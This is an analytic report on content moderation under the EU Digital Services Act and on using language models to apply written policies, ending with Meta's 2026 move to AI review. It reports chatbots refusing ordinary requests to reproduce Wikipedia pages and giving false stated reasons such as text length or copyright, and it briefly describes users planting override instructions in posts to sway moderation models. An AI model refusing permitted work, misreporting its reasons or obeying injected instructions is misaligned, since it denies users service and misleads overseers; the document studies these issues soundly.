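Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess, at least once a year, the risks its service creates. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. They also include harm to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, so removing too much content counts as a risk, as does removing too little. The assessment must examine the platform's moderation systems and take regional and linguistic differences into account. Meta would therefore have to look within the EU for disparities like the one BSR found between Arabic and Hebrew.

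A company must also assess the risks before it introduces "functionalities" that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It is unclear whether a new speech rule or a higher threshold counts as a functionality. If neither does, a company could still change its rules in six weeks, as Meta did in January 2025, and wait until its next annual assessment to examine the effects.

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they have found. They can, for example, change their rules, retest their algorithms or add moderators.

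Every year, independent auditors check whether the company has met its duties. Article 37 bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services on the same matters, and those whose fee depends on the result. The auditors' opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will change and to justify any recommendation it rejects.

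Under Article 41, the company must also have a head of compliance who is independent of its operations and reports directly to top management. This resembles the separation of staff that Douek proposed. Top management must approve the company's risk policies at least once a year and is accountable for how the company manages those risks. That should make responsibility easier to trace, although top management could approve a policy without seeing a confidence threshold or the number of mistakes it causes.

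Articles 15 and 42 require companies to publish reports every six months on removals, complaints, reversals, and the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Companies must also publish their risk assessments and audits, though they may cut confidential passages.

Under the Commission's templates, companies report their moderation accuracy in the EU's 24 official languages. Arabic is not one of them, so a company can comply fully without revealing how well it moderates Arabic posts by people in France or Germany.

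### Billions of statements

Platforms must also file their statements of reasons in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms in 180 days, 43% of them describing fully automated decisions. Most of the statements have little to do with speech. Maynard, who tracks the filings on a personal site also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, notes that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone can file hundreds of millions of product delistings a month.

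*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The automated share depended heavily on how each company labels its decisions. TikTok marked 91% as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, even though Meta had reported that 81% of Facebook's removals in the first half of the year were automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and dated them to the day the user posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

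The same period was the first for which platforms had to use a common template for their six-monthly reports, so Trujillo and colleagues could compare the reports with the database. The two should match on how often a platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its own rules.

| Service | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
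| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook's two figures differ by about 7%, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it filed statements for in the database. Users may still have received explanations when statements are missing, because telling a user and filing a copy are separate tasks. X's report was so much better than its database filings that Trujillo and colleagues suspect independent teams prepared them. Some filings were also late. The Act requires platforms to file "without undue delay", but X's median delay was about 31 days and TikTok's about 18.

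Audits of the database's first months, including *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), had found similar problems. Platforms often cited their terms of service without identifying the provision a user had broken. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) attributes these problems to self-reporting and the design of the forms, which let a company comply formally while disclosing very little.

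Even a complete database would not show which decisions were wrong, because it describes the decisions but doesn't include the posts. A researcher can count how often a platform removed posts as hate speech but can't check whether they were hate speech.

### The first comparable error rates

The common reports come closer to measuring mistakes. These are some of the overall figures that companies gave for their automated moderation.

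| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software appears to be perfectly accurate even though it misses nearly half of all violations, because accuracy normally includes every harmless post that the software correctly left alone. If one post in 1,000 broke a rule, software with Facebook's precision and recall would be 99.95% accurate, which rounds to 100%. A program that never removed anything would be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy, the term the Act uses, is therefore almost useless as a measure when violations are rare.

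Facebook's recall is more informative because Meta's worldwide precision reports don't cover missed violations. The 96% precision is higher than the roughly 90% Meta reported worldwide in late 2025, but the two figures cover different places and may cover different tools.

Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. But YouTube may have defined a missed violation differently from the other companies, in which case their figures are not comparable, even though they all report them in the same column of the same template. Nobody outside the companies labelled the samples, and a company that searches less thoroughly for missed violations will report better recall.

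The breakdown by language could have been the most useful part. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, but X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts. A figure for Belgium, for example, combines Dutch, French and German, so software that worked badly in one of them could still look adequate.

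### Why a 30% reversal rate is not an error rate

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions directly to platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. These reversals are a substantial benefit to users. The 30% covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the platforms' error rate across all decisions.

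In the second half of 2024, EU users challenged more than 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok, and almost 35% of the challenges succeeded, according to a document on the website of the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament. If reviewers decided the appeals correctly, about 5.6 million of those removals were mistakes.

To estimate how many decisions nobody appealed, one can use the 486 million actions that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok reported for the second half of 2025. The match is rough, because that figure is from a year later and includes suspended accounts. On this basis, users appealed about 3.3% of decisions. If *a* is the share of decisions that users appeal, *R* is again the reversal rate and *u* is the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong, then

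error rate = *aR* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

| Unappealed decisions that were wrong | All wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5.6 million | 1.2% |
| 5% | 29 million | 6% |
| 35% | 170 million | 35% |

All three rows are consistent with the same appeals and the same reversal rate. Because *a* is so small, the error rate depends almost entirely on *u*. Appeals provide no direct evidence of *u*. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the published figures don't rule it out.

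Reviewers could answer the question with little effort by checking a random sample. If they examined 1,000 unappealed decisions and found 50 mistakes, the overall error rate would be about 6%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directed a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, suggested before the Act passed that users might get fairer results if platforms used their resources to check samples like this (*The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, 2022). She also pointed out that spammers and trolls file many groundless appeals.

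At one minute per decision, reviewing 16 million appeals takes about 267,000 hours. Reviewing a separate sample of 1,000 decisions for each of ten rules in each of 24 languages would take 4,000 hours, or 1.5% as long, so a company that can staff the appeals can easily staff the samples too. The company would learn far more from the samples about where its errors fall, but reviewing them would restore only the posts that happened to be included.

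### Disputes outside the platform

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It began with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute Settlements*. RTÉ (2025), Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that it would in future be funded by the fees it charges platforms for each case. This gives it a financial interest in attracting disputes, though the Act forbids dispute bodies from linking their members' pay to the outcome of a case.

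Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were eligible, and the centre made more than 10,200 decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
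| Platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users formally won 88% of these decisions, but most of the wins had little practical value. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user without having seen it, and the platform can then ignore the ruling. Most of these rulings concerned suspended accounts, where users have the most to lose. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre said platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content.

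The centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review. This isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people chose which disputes to bring. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three civil society organisations that had searched for hate speech.

These organisations partly correct the bias of early appeals to the Oversight Board, in most of which users sought to restore their own posts. At Appeals Centre Europe, 39% of eligible disputes were requests to remove something, and only 16% were requests to restore a post. Most of the rest concerned accounts. The Slovak association digiQ brought disputes about attacks on Roma, migrants and others, mostly in Slovak, and the centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed. According to the centre, these posts had either escaped the automated filters or never been assessed.

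In March 2026 the centre passed such examples to the Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. Regulators can use individual disputes to decide what to investigate. Facebook and Instagram have published recall for Slovak, so a regulator could check whether it is consistent with what digiQ found.

The disputes have done less to help the people under attack. The centre knew of only a handful of cases where platforms had carried out its decisions for the three organisations, and said platforms had rejected or ignored the rest. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions they implement, so users should not have to rely on the centre for that information. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average, which is usually too late to limit a post's spread.

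The Commission has begun to act on the platforms' own appeal systems. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) records the Commission's preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Article 20 requires platforms to let users submit "adequately substantiated" complaints, which users can't do with a form that has no room for an explanation. Such a form would also hide faults in the rules themselves, like the one that led to the removals of "shaheed".

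### Keller's objection

*The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (Keller, 2024) describes moderation turning into a compliance task, like a bank's checks on its transactions. Keller supports much of the Act but worries about how auditing affects speech rules. Auditors are not supposed to say which speech rule is right. One told her that he would instead ask what process a company used to arrive at a rule, and what data justified it.

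Audits give companies a reason to prefer rules and procedures that will look good to auditors. Some moderation staff expected regulators to focus on how quickly platforms resolve complaints, because speed is easy to count and seems neutral. Moderators under time pressure may then favour rules they can enforce with one click. Staff might also eventually write rules to match the database's fixed categories, which include gender-based violence but not violence based on sexual orientation.

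Keller uses the napalm photograph as an example. An auditor could not tell from a list of systemic risks whether Facebook should leave it up. In 2016, Facebook could have shown an auditor a written rule, trained reviewers and consistent decisions, and it would still have deleted the photograph.

Citron and Waldman similarly fear that compliance staff look for ways to satisfy the law instead of ways to make a platform safer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* They concede that the same steps could do both. But a moderator at a smaller platform told Keller that her team already spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe".

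Keller gives much of the best reply to her own argument when she concedes that unless outsiders can see how moderation works, "platforms can only ever check their own homework". Facebook had also turned speech into metrics long before the Act, when it scored its contractors' reviewers for accuracy. Without a law, the company would still have such numbers, but the public would see only those it chose to release.

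The danger of bad metrics is therefore a reason to use better ones. Regulators could ask for error rates from independently labelled random samples and pay less attention to speed. Auditors could also check whether anyone who can change the rules reads users' complaints, which would have been much more useful in 2016 than counting consistent decisions.

This reply is weaker against Keller's other fear, that governments will use the regulation of systems to suppress lawful speech. The European Commission notes that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, rather than in response to reports of illegal content. Officials who press for stricter moderation are therefore mostly pressing platforms over their own rules, which can cover lawful speech. The 99% figure does overstate how much of the content was lawful, because LinkedIn and Pinterest count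 content that breaks both the law and their rules as a violation of their rules, and Snapchat marked 28.9% of its decisions under its terms as also involving illegal content. Even so, publishing every request that officials make to platforms would be a better safeguard than trusting officials to stay neutral about speech.

Keller counts the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 among the laws behind the same shift. It relies more heavily on regulating systems than the EU's law does. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and use proportionate systems and processes to reduce it. Ofcom can investigate and fine services that don't, but it does not rule on individual posts. Eligible organisations can bring it "super-complaints" about wider patterns of harm, which resemble the aggregated claims Douek proposed. Platforms must still run a complaints procedure, but the British law did not create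 outside dispute bodies. If a platform rejects a complaint about the removal of a harmless post, a user in Dublin can go to Appeals Centre Europe, though the platform may ignore its decision. A user in London has no equivalent body.

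## Giving the written policy to a language model

Auditors and regulators can read a platform's rules, but most of the classifiers that enforce those rules learn from labeled examples instead. People label thousands of posts according to the policy, and the classifier learns what the posts they marked as violations have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". If the policy changes, people have to label posts again and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

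Policy-as-prompt removes that step. A company gives the written policy and a post to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. An employee can then change every later decision by editing a sentence.

Policy-as-prompt improves tracking because the policy writers' own words are part of the input to each decision. At Facebook, the policy staff's reasons passed through guidelines, trainers and contracted reviewers before they reached a classifier, and any of these steps could distort them.

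One advantage of the older method, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) points out, is that thousands of labels tend to average out individual mistakes. If one reviewer misunderstands a rule, the other reviewers' labels dilute the error. A prompt has no such redundancy, so a badly written clause can affect every post it covers.

### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to find such clauses. Policy experts write a guideline, then label a small number of examples. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, labels the same examples from the policy text without seeing the experts' answers. The experts review the cases where the labels differ, ask the model for its reasons, and rewrite whatever was unclear in the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied. The post thanks Dave Willner, who had written Facebook's first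 long rulebook.

OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the model's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained moderators, but well-trained moderators did better in every area tested.

Suppose a platform has the rule "Remove posts that celebrate an injury", and its experts and a language model label the same 200 posts. One is a photograph of a bleeding protester with the caption "So proud of him". The experts leave it up because the user is praising the protester's courage. The model marks it for removal, with the explanation that the caption expresses pride in what the picture shows. Both readings are reasonable because the rule doesn't specify what the user has to be celebrating.

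The experts rewrite the rule: "Remove posts that approve of an injury or of the person who caused it. Praise for the injured person is allowed." The model now leaves up the photograph and ten similar posts, but it also leaves up three posts that praise gunmen wounded during their own attacks, which the experts wanted to remove. They add "unless that person was injured while attacking others".

| Version of the rule | Old disagreements resolved | New disagreements | Disagreements left |
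|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | | | 18 |
| Allows praise for the injured person | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Excludes praise for attackers | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The model now agrees with the experts on 96.5% of the posts, but this figure overstates how well the rule works, because the experts wrote the last two versions while looking at these posts. They need to test the rule on posts that nobody used in drafting it. The new exception may also cause problems later, since a protester who threw a stone before the police hit him was arguably attacking others. If none of the 200 posts includes such a case, the experts won't notice the problem.

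The method is good at finding unclear rules but can miss bad ones. Facebook's trainers and a model given their rule would both have marked the napalm photograph for removal, so there would have been no disagreement to discuss.

### Models that accept any policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models made for this work. They are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a decision with its written reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a shop to find fake reviews.

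The models are based on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. Engineers trained it by rewarding it when its judgments under a policy matched those of human experts. Labelled examples therefore still matter, but they teach the model how to apply policies in general.

A model might still ignore the policy and rely on its own idea of what is harmful. To prevent this, *CoPE* (2025), a small moderation model, was trained on identical posts with contradictory labels. The right label depended on small differences between policies, such as whether a hate speech rule protected a particular group, so the model could not succeed by memorising posts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests the same ability with images. It is close to a direct test of tracking, because a model gets credit only if it judges the same image correctly under two policies that require opposite answers.

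OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies at once and get all of them right. The larger safeguard model did so on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

These scores understate how accurate a model is under each policy. If a model is right under each policy with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it is right under all *k* policies with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. A score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten.

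OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its new models, which are also too slow and expensive to run on everything. In some of its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner should examine, so the written policy has no effect on content that these classifiers wrongly pass as harmless. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of the computing power for some recent launches.

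### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tests how well general-purpose models apply a real platform's policy, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample of everything users had posted. Two researchers labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers gave the models its public policy and more detailed rules from a company that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

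The table shows the results for the random sample. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 with the full policy | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 with the full policy | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
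| Llama Guard 4 with the full policy | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system. The models do find more violations, but nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless, while Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts in this sample. A platform that mainly wanted to avoid false positives might reasonably keep the older system.

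Violations were also more common here than on many platforms, at 2.7% of the sample. Gemini's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless posts. If only one post in 1,000 broke a rule and both error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 4%, meaning that about 96% of the posts it flagged would be harmless. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only about 27 violations. Still, it shows why a company can't let such a model delete everything it flags.

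Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, compared with short definitions of each violation. Llama Guard, a model trained on a fixed list of harms, improved when given Bluesky's policy but still did much worse than the general-purpose model it was built from, which scored 0.44. Llama Guard's training on fixed harms seems to have made it harder to direct through a new policy.

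### The same rule in different words

Models respond to how a rule is worded as well as to what it means. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 requests that users had written to create playlists. Moderators had already labelled each request as harmless or as a particular kind of violation. The model was given several versions of a policy, all with much the same meaning. It was most accurate with a version that used headings and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

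Two other versions had almost the same overall accuracy, 78.90% for one that changed only the punctuation and 78.97% for one with more concise wording. Yet they led to different decisions on some of the same requests, so some users might have lost out because of differences in punctuation or wording. Each version produced about 445 mistakes, and the averages alone can't show whether these were the same mistakes. If none overlapped, the choice between the two versions would have determined whether the model was right about some 890 requests.

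Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated the effects of wording from those of meaning. They studied models that judge whether AI agents have behaved safely, but the task is similar, since the model reads a policy and decides whether a record breaks it. Three people checked that each rewritten policy had the same meaning as the original. The researchers also ran the original policy several times, because a model can give different answers to identical input. They then calculated

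excess changes = changes after rewriting − changes when nothing was rewritten.

Finally, they replaced a strict policy with a more lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Model | Changes with identical text | Excess after restructuring sentences | Excess after moving exceptions | Changes under a more lenient policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
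| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that the models followed the policy, with some interference from its layout. The lenient policy changed between a third and two-thirds of verdicts for most models, and 515 of the 516 changes went in the intended direction. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy changed at most 9.1% more verdicts than chance did. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that the models react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

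Edits that don't change a policy's meaning can still change a model's verdicts, which matters to a policy writer who tidies up a document and expects nothing to happen. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit dates changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the main comparison, changed no more verdicts after rewriting than it did when the text stayed the same, so better models may largely solve this problem. But it still changed 6.3% of its verdicts on unchanged text. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rate on ordinary posts might be lower.

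Small models can be much more erratic. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", without changing the policy, cut one model's false alarm rate on a benchmark from 26% to 4% but raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%.

Companies could avoid some of these effects by giving models past decisions instead of rules. In *Case as Judge* (2026), software compares a new post with stored cases and decides the outcome by a vote among similar ones. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases. Majumdar and colleagues tried a simpler version by giving Gemini 3.5 example posts. Its F1 score was 0.59, almost the same as with written rules, but using examples cost 2.7 times as much. Users would also find it harder to learn what was allowed from old cases than from a written rule.

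### The same rule under a different model

A company can change its decisions without changing its policy by updating the model that applies it. The clearest evidence comes from outside content moderation. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave successive versions of a model the same instructions for reviewing scientific papers. When the instructions said that about 30% of submissions would be accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across several versions of the instructions, the models' acceptance rates differed by 43 to 79 percentage points, while changing the instructions moved any one model's rate by at most 25 points. Each model rated only 24 papers in this comparison, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

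*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five model updates it examined changed how severely models marked essays. Some made the marking harsher and others more lenient, even within one company's models. A platform therefore can't assume that a new model will be stricter and adjust for it in advance.

Outsiders may see that a model's refusals have changed without being able to identify why. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, although OpenAI had announced no change. GPT-5's refusal rate on that topic did not increase.

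These percentages are imprecise because each topic had only about ten pages and the researchers normally ran each page once per round. When refusals on abortion also rose, they ran individual pages 100 more times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times, and an unrelated page never. The study measures what chatbots will repeat, not how a platform applies its policy. Dai and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had changed a rule, a model or something else.

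A platform using the same model would have the same difficulty unless it kept its own test set. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. The log should also record the model version, because a model update could change thousands of decisions even if the prompt stayed the same. Before each update, staff could test the new version on the golden set, the posts their experts have labelled, and delay the update if the results changed too much.

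Models from different companies also disagree when given the same policy. In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same verdict on between 63% and 88% of cases. Gemma 4 sometimes labelled a Bluesky post rude when Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. The researchers agreed with each other on which decision was better in only 40% of these cases, so some of the disagreement comes from the policy rather than the models.

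### Languages and communities

A language model that can already process Arabic and Hebrew could in principle apply one policy to content in both languages, without the separate classifiers that Meta needed. Little published evidence shows how evenly such models do this.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard's scores on a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, which did not include Hebrew. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 82.1% in Arabic, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that the test does not directly measure how well the model applies a policy. A model that scores lower in Yoruba will probably also interpret Yoruba posts less accurately, but nobody can calculate from these scores how many it would wrongly flag. Weng and colleagues used only English policies.

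Even within English, some groups may face more errors than others. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or friendship. The systems agreed poorly with these judgments, with overall scores from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly every system scored below zero on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

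The task was unusually hard, because the annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. Several of the models were also about two years old. But the experiment included a useful test of adding one clause to a policy. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes a written policy and returns the probability that a post breaks it. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as they had hoped, but also by 0.06 for insults.

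ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it had been flagging too much. Chance and Chang conclude that the clause made the model flag less without making it better at distinguishing reclaimed use from insults. A policy writer who looked only at the improved score might think the model was applying the exception correctly and miss that some insults were now more likely to stay up.

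### Explanations that may not be the reason

Older classifiers return a score, while a language model can also explain its decision in words. In the example of the protester, the model's explanation helped the experts find the ambiguous phrase. An explanation can help in this way even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision, because it may still point to a reading that the policy allows.

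Using the explanation as evidence in an appeal is riskier. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. Dai and colleagues found similar problems with chatbots' stated reasons for refusing. GPT-4.1 gave the text's length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it had repeated longer articles in more than 380 instances. It also sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

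Chance and Chang found that giving models definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer instructions, and when models were given these, it became one of the most distinctive words in their explanations for calling a slur derogatory. The explanations sounded more faithful to the policy, but some models' decisions became less accurate.

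The rules that models cite are related to their decisions. In the Bluesky experiment, Gemma and Qwen cited similar rules when they agreed and noticeably different ones when they disagreed. This could mean that the rules influenced the decisions, or that each model decided first and then found a rule to fit. To find out which, staff could delete the cited rule from the policy, run the model again, and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the platform shouldn't tell the user that this rule was the reason.

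### Who answers for the prompt

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that even a well-written prompt can't fully control a model. The platform's policy is one layer in a "prompt stack", and instructions from the model's developer normally take priority over it. Users can also try to override the policy by writing instructions to the model in their posts.

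OpenAI's technical report gives some idea of this second risk. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the models they were built from. A moderation model reads what users write even if it never talks to them, and a spammer has good reason to add a line saying that the post is harmless. OpenAI considers the test result less important because it doesn't recommend using the safeguard models to talk to users.

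When a decision is wrong, it can be hard to tell who is responsible. Palla and colleagues note that the fault may lie in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both, and that policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's developer all contribute. The platform may not have written the policy itself. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made rules on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI urges developers to adapt them and observes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules. If a small company copies the rules unchanged, it may have nobody who knows what content they will remove.

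Neumann and colleagues conclude that because models can't take responsibility, they should only assist human decisions. They are right that models can't take responsibility, but the same is true of matching banks and older classifiers, which have removed posts without human approval for years. A head of policy could meet the tracing condition without approving each post if he or she has seen the test results for the current prompt and model, broken down by language, and takes responsibility for them.

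Their argument about expertise is harder to answer. Moderators who apply a rule every day learn where it fails, and volunteers who run their own online communities change the rules as they discuss difficult cases. If a model takes over the work, fewer people will learn where the rules fail. Palla and colleagues add that policy writers may start to prefer simple rules that a model can apply, even when a more flexible rule would serve users better. A company that replaces its reviewers, as Meta began to do in 2026, would still need people who know the dialects and local events to label the posts on which it tests the model.

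## Meta's replacement of human reviewers in 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that AI systems would take over much of the content review that people still did. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the systems use large language models. Meta had already said in May 2025 that such models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

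Under Meta's plan (2026), people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. People would also continue to write the Community Standards, which did not change, and would train and evaluate the models. The models would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, the kind of work that had harmed some of Facebook's contracted reviewers. They would also take over subjects such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. Meta did not say whether people or models would judge cases outside these groups, such as an angry caption that might be a threat.

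Meta said it would switch to a model only after the model had consistently done better than existing methods in all of Meta's tests, including a comparison with its most experienced reviewers. Each model would also have to meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta did not publish. Meta also did not explain how it would weigh wrongful removals against missed violations, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that improves on one and gets worse on the other would count as "better".

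The models were also supposed to cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. This could help people whose languages Meta had neglected, provided the models can identify threats and jokes accurately in those languages.

Meta planned to rely less on outside companies such as Accenture, which supplied many of its reviewers. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta employed thousands of contractors and had not said how many it would cut.

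### Half of review requests by June

In March, Meta expected the change to take "the next few years". By June, language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% before the end of the year.

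The Financial Times was describing requests for review, and only for certain content, but some coverage turned this into a figure about jobs. Hutchinson (2026) is headlined *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, and EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* referred to more than 90% of review employees. The share of requests that models handle can be much larger than the share of work they save. Suppose reviewers receive 90 easy requests that take 30 seconds each and 10 hard ones that take five minutes each. If models take all the easy ones, they handle 90% of the requests but save only 45 of the reviewers' 95 minutes, or 47% of the work.

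The figures also exclude the many posts that matching banks and older classifiers already handled without human review. Half of human review requests is therefore much less than half of all moderation, though it includes many of the cases the older software could not settle.

The newspaper's sources said Meta was mainly trying to help fund its enormous investment in AI, and that the change would save it billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said the models improved quality. It may well want both savings and better quality, but a company that expects to save billions has a strong reason to decide that a model has passed its tests.

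An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Other internal critics thought Meta did not adequately measure the models' performance, which Meta disputed.

### What Meta's tests show

Meta's most impressive result came from an early test on posts that solicit sex. A new system caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers did, and its rate of mistakes was over 60% lower. Changing the threshold for flagging posts can't produce both improvements at once, so the new system was better at the task.

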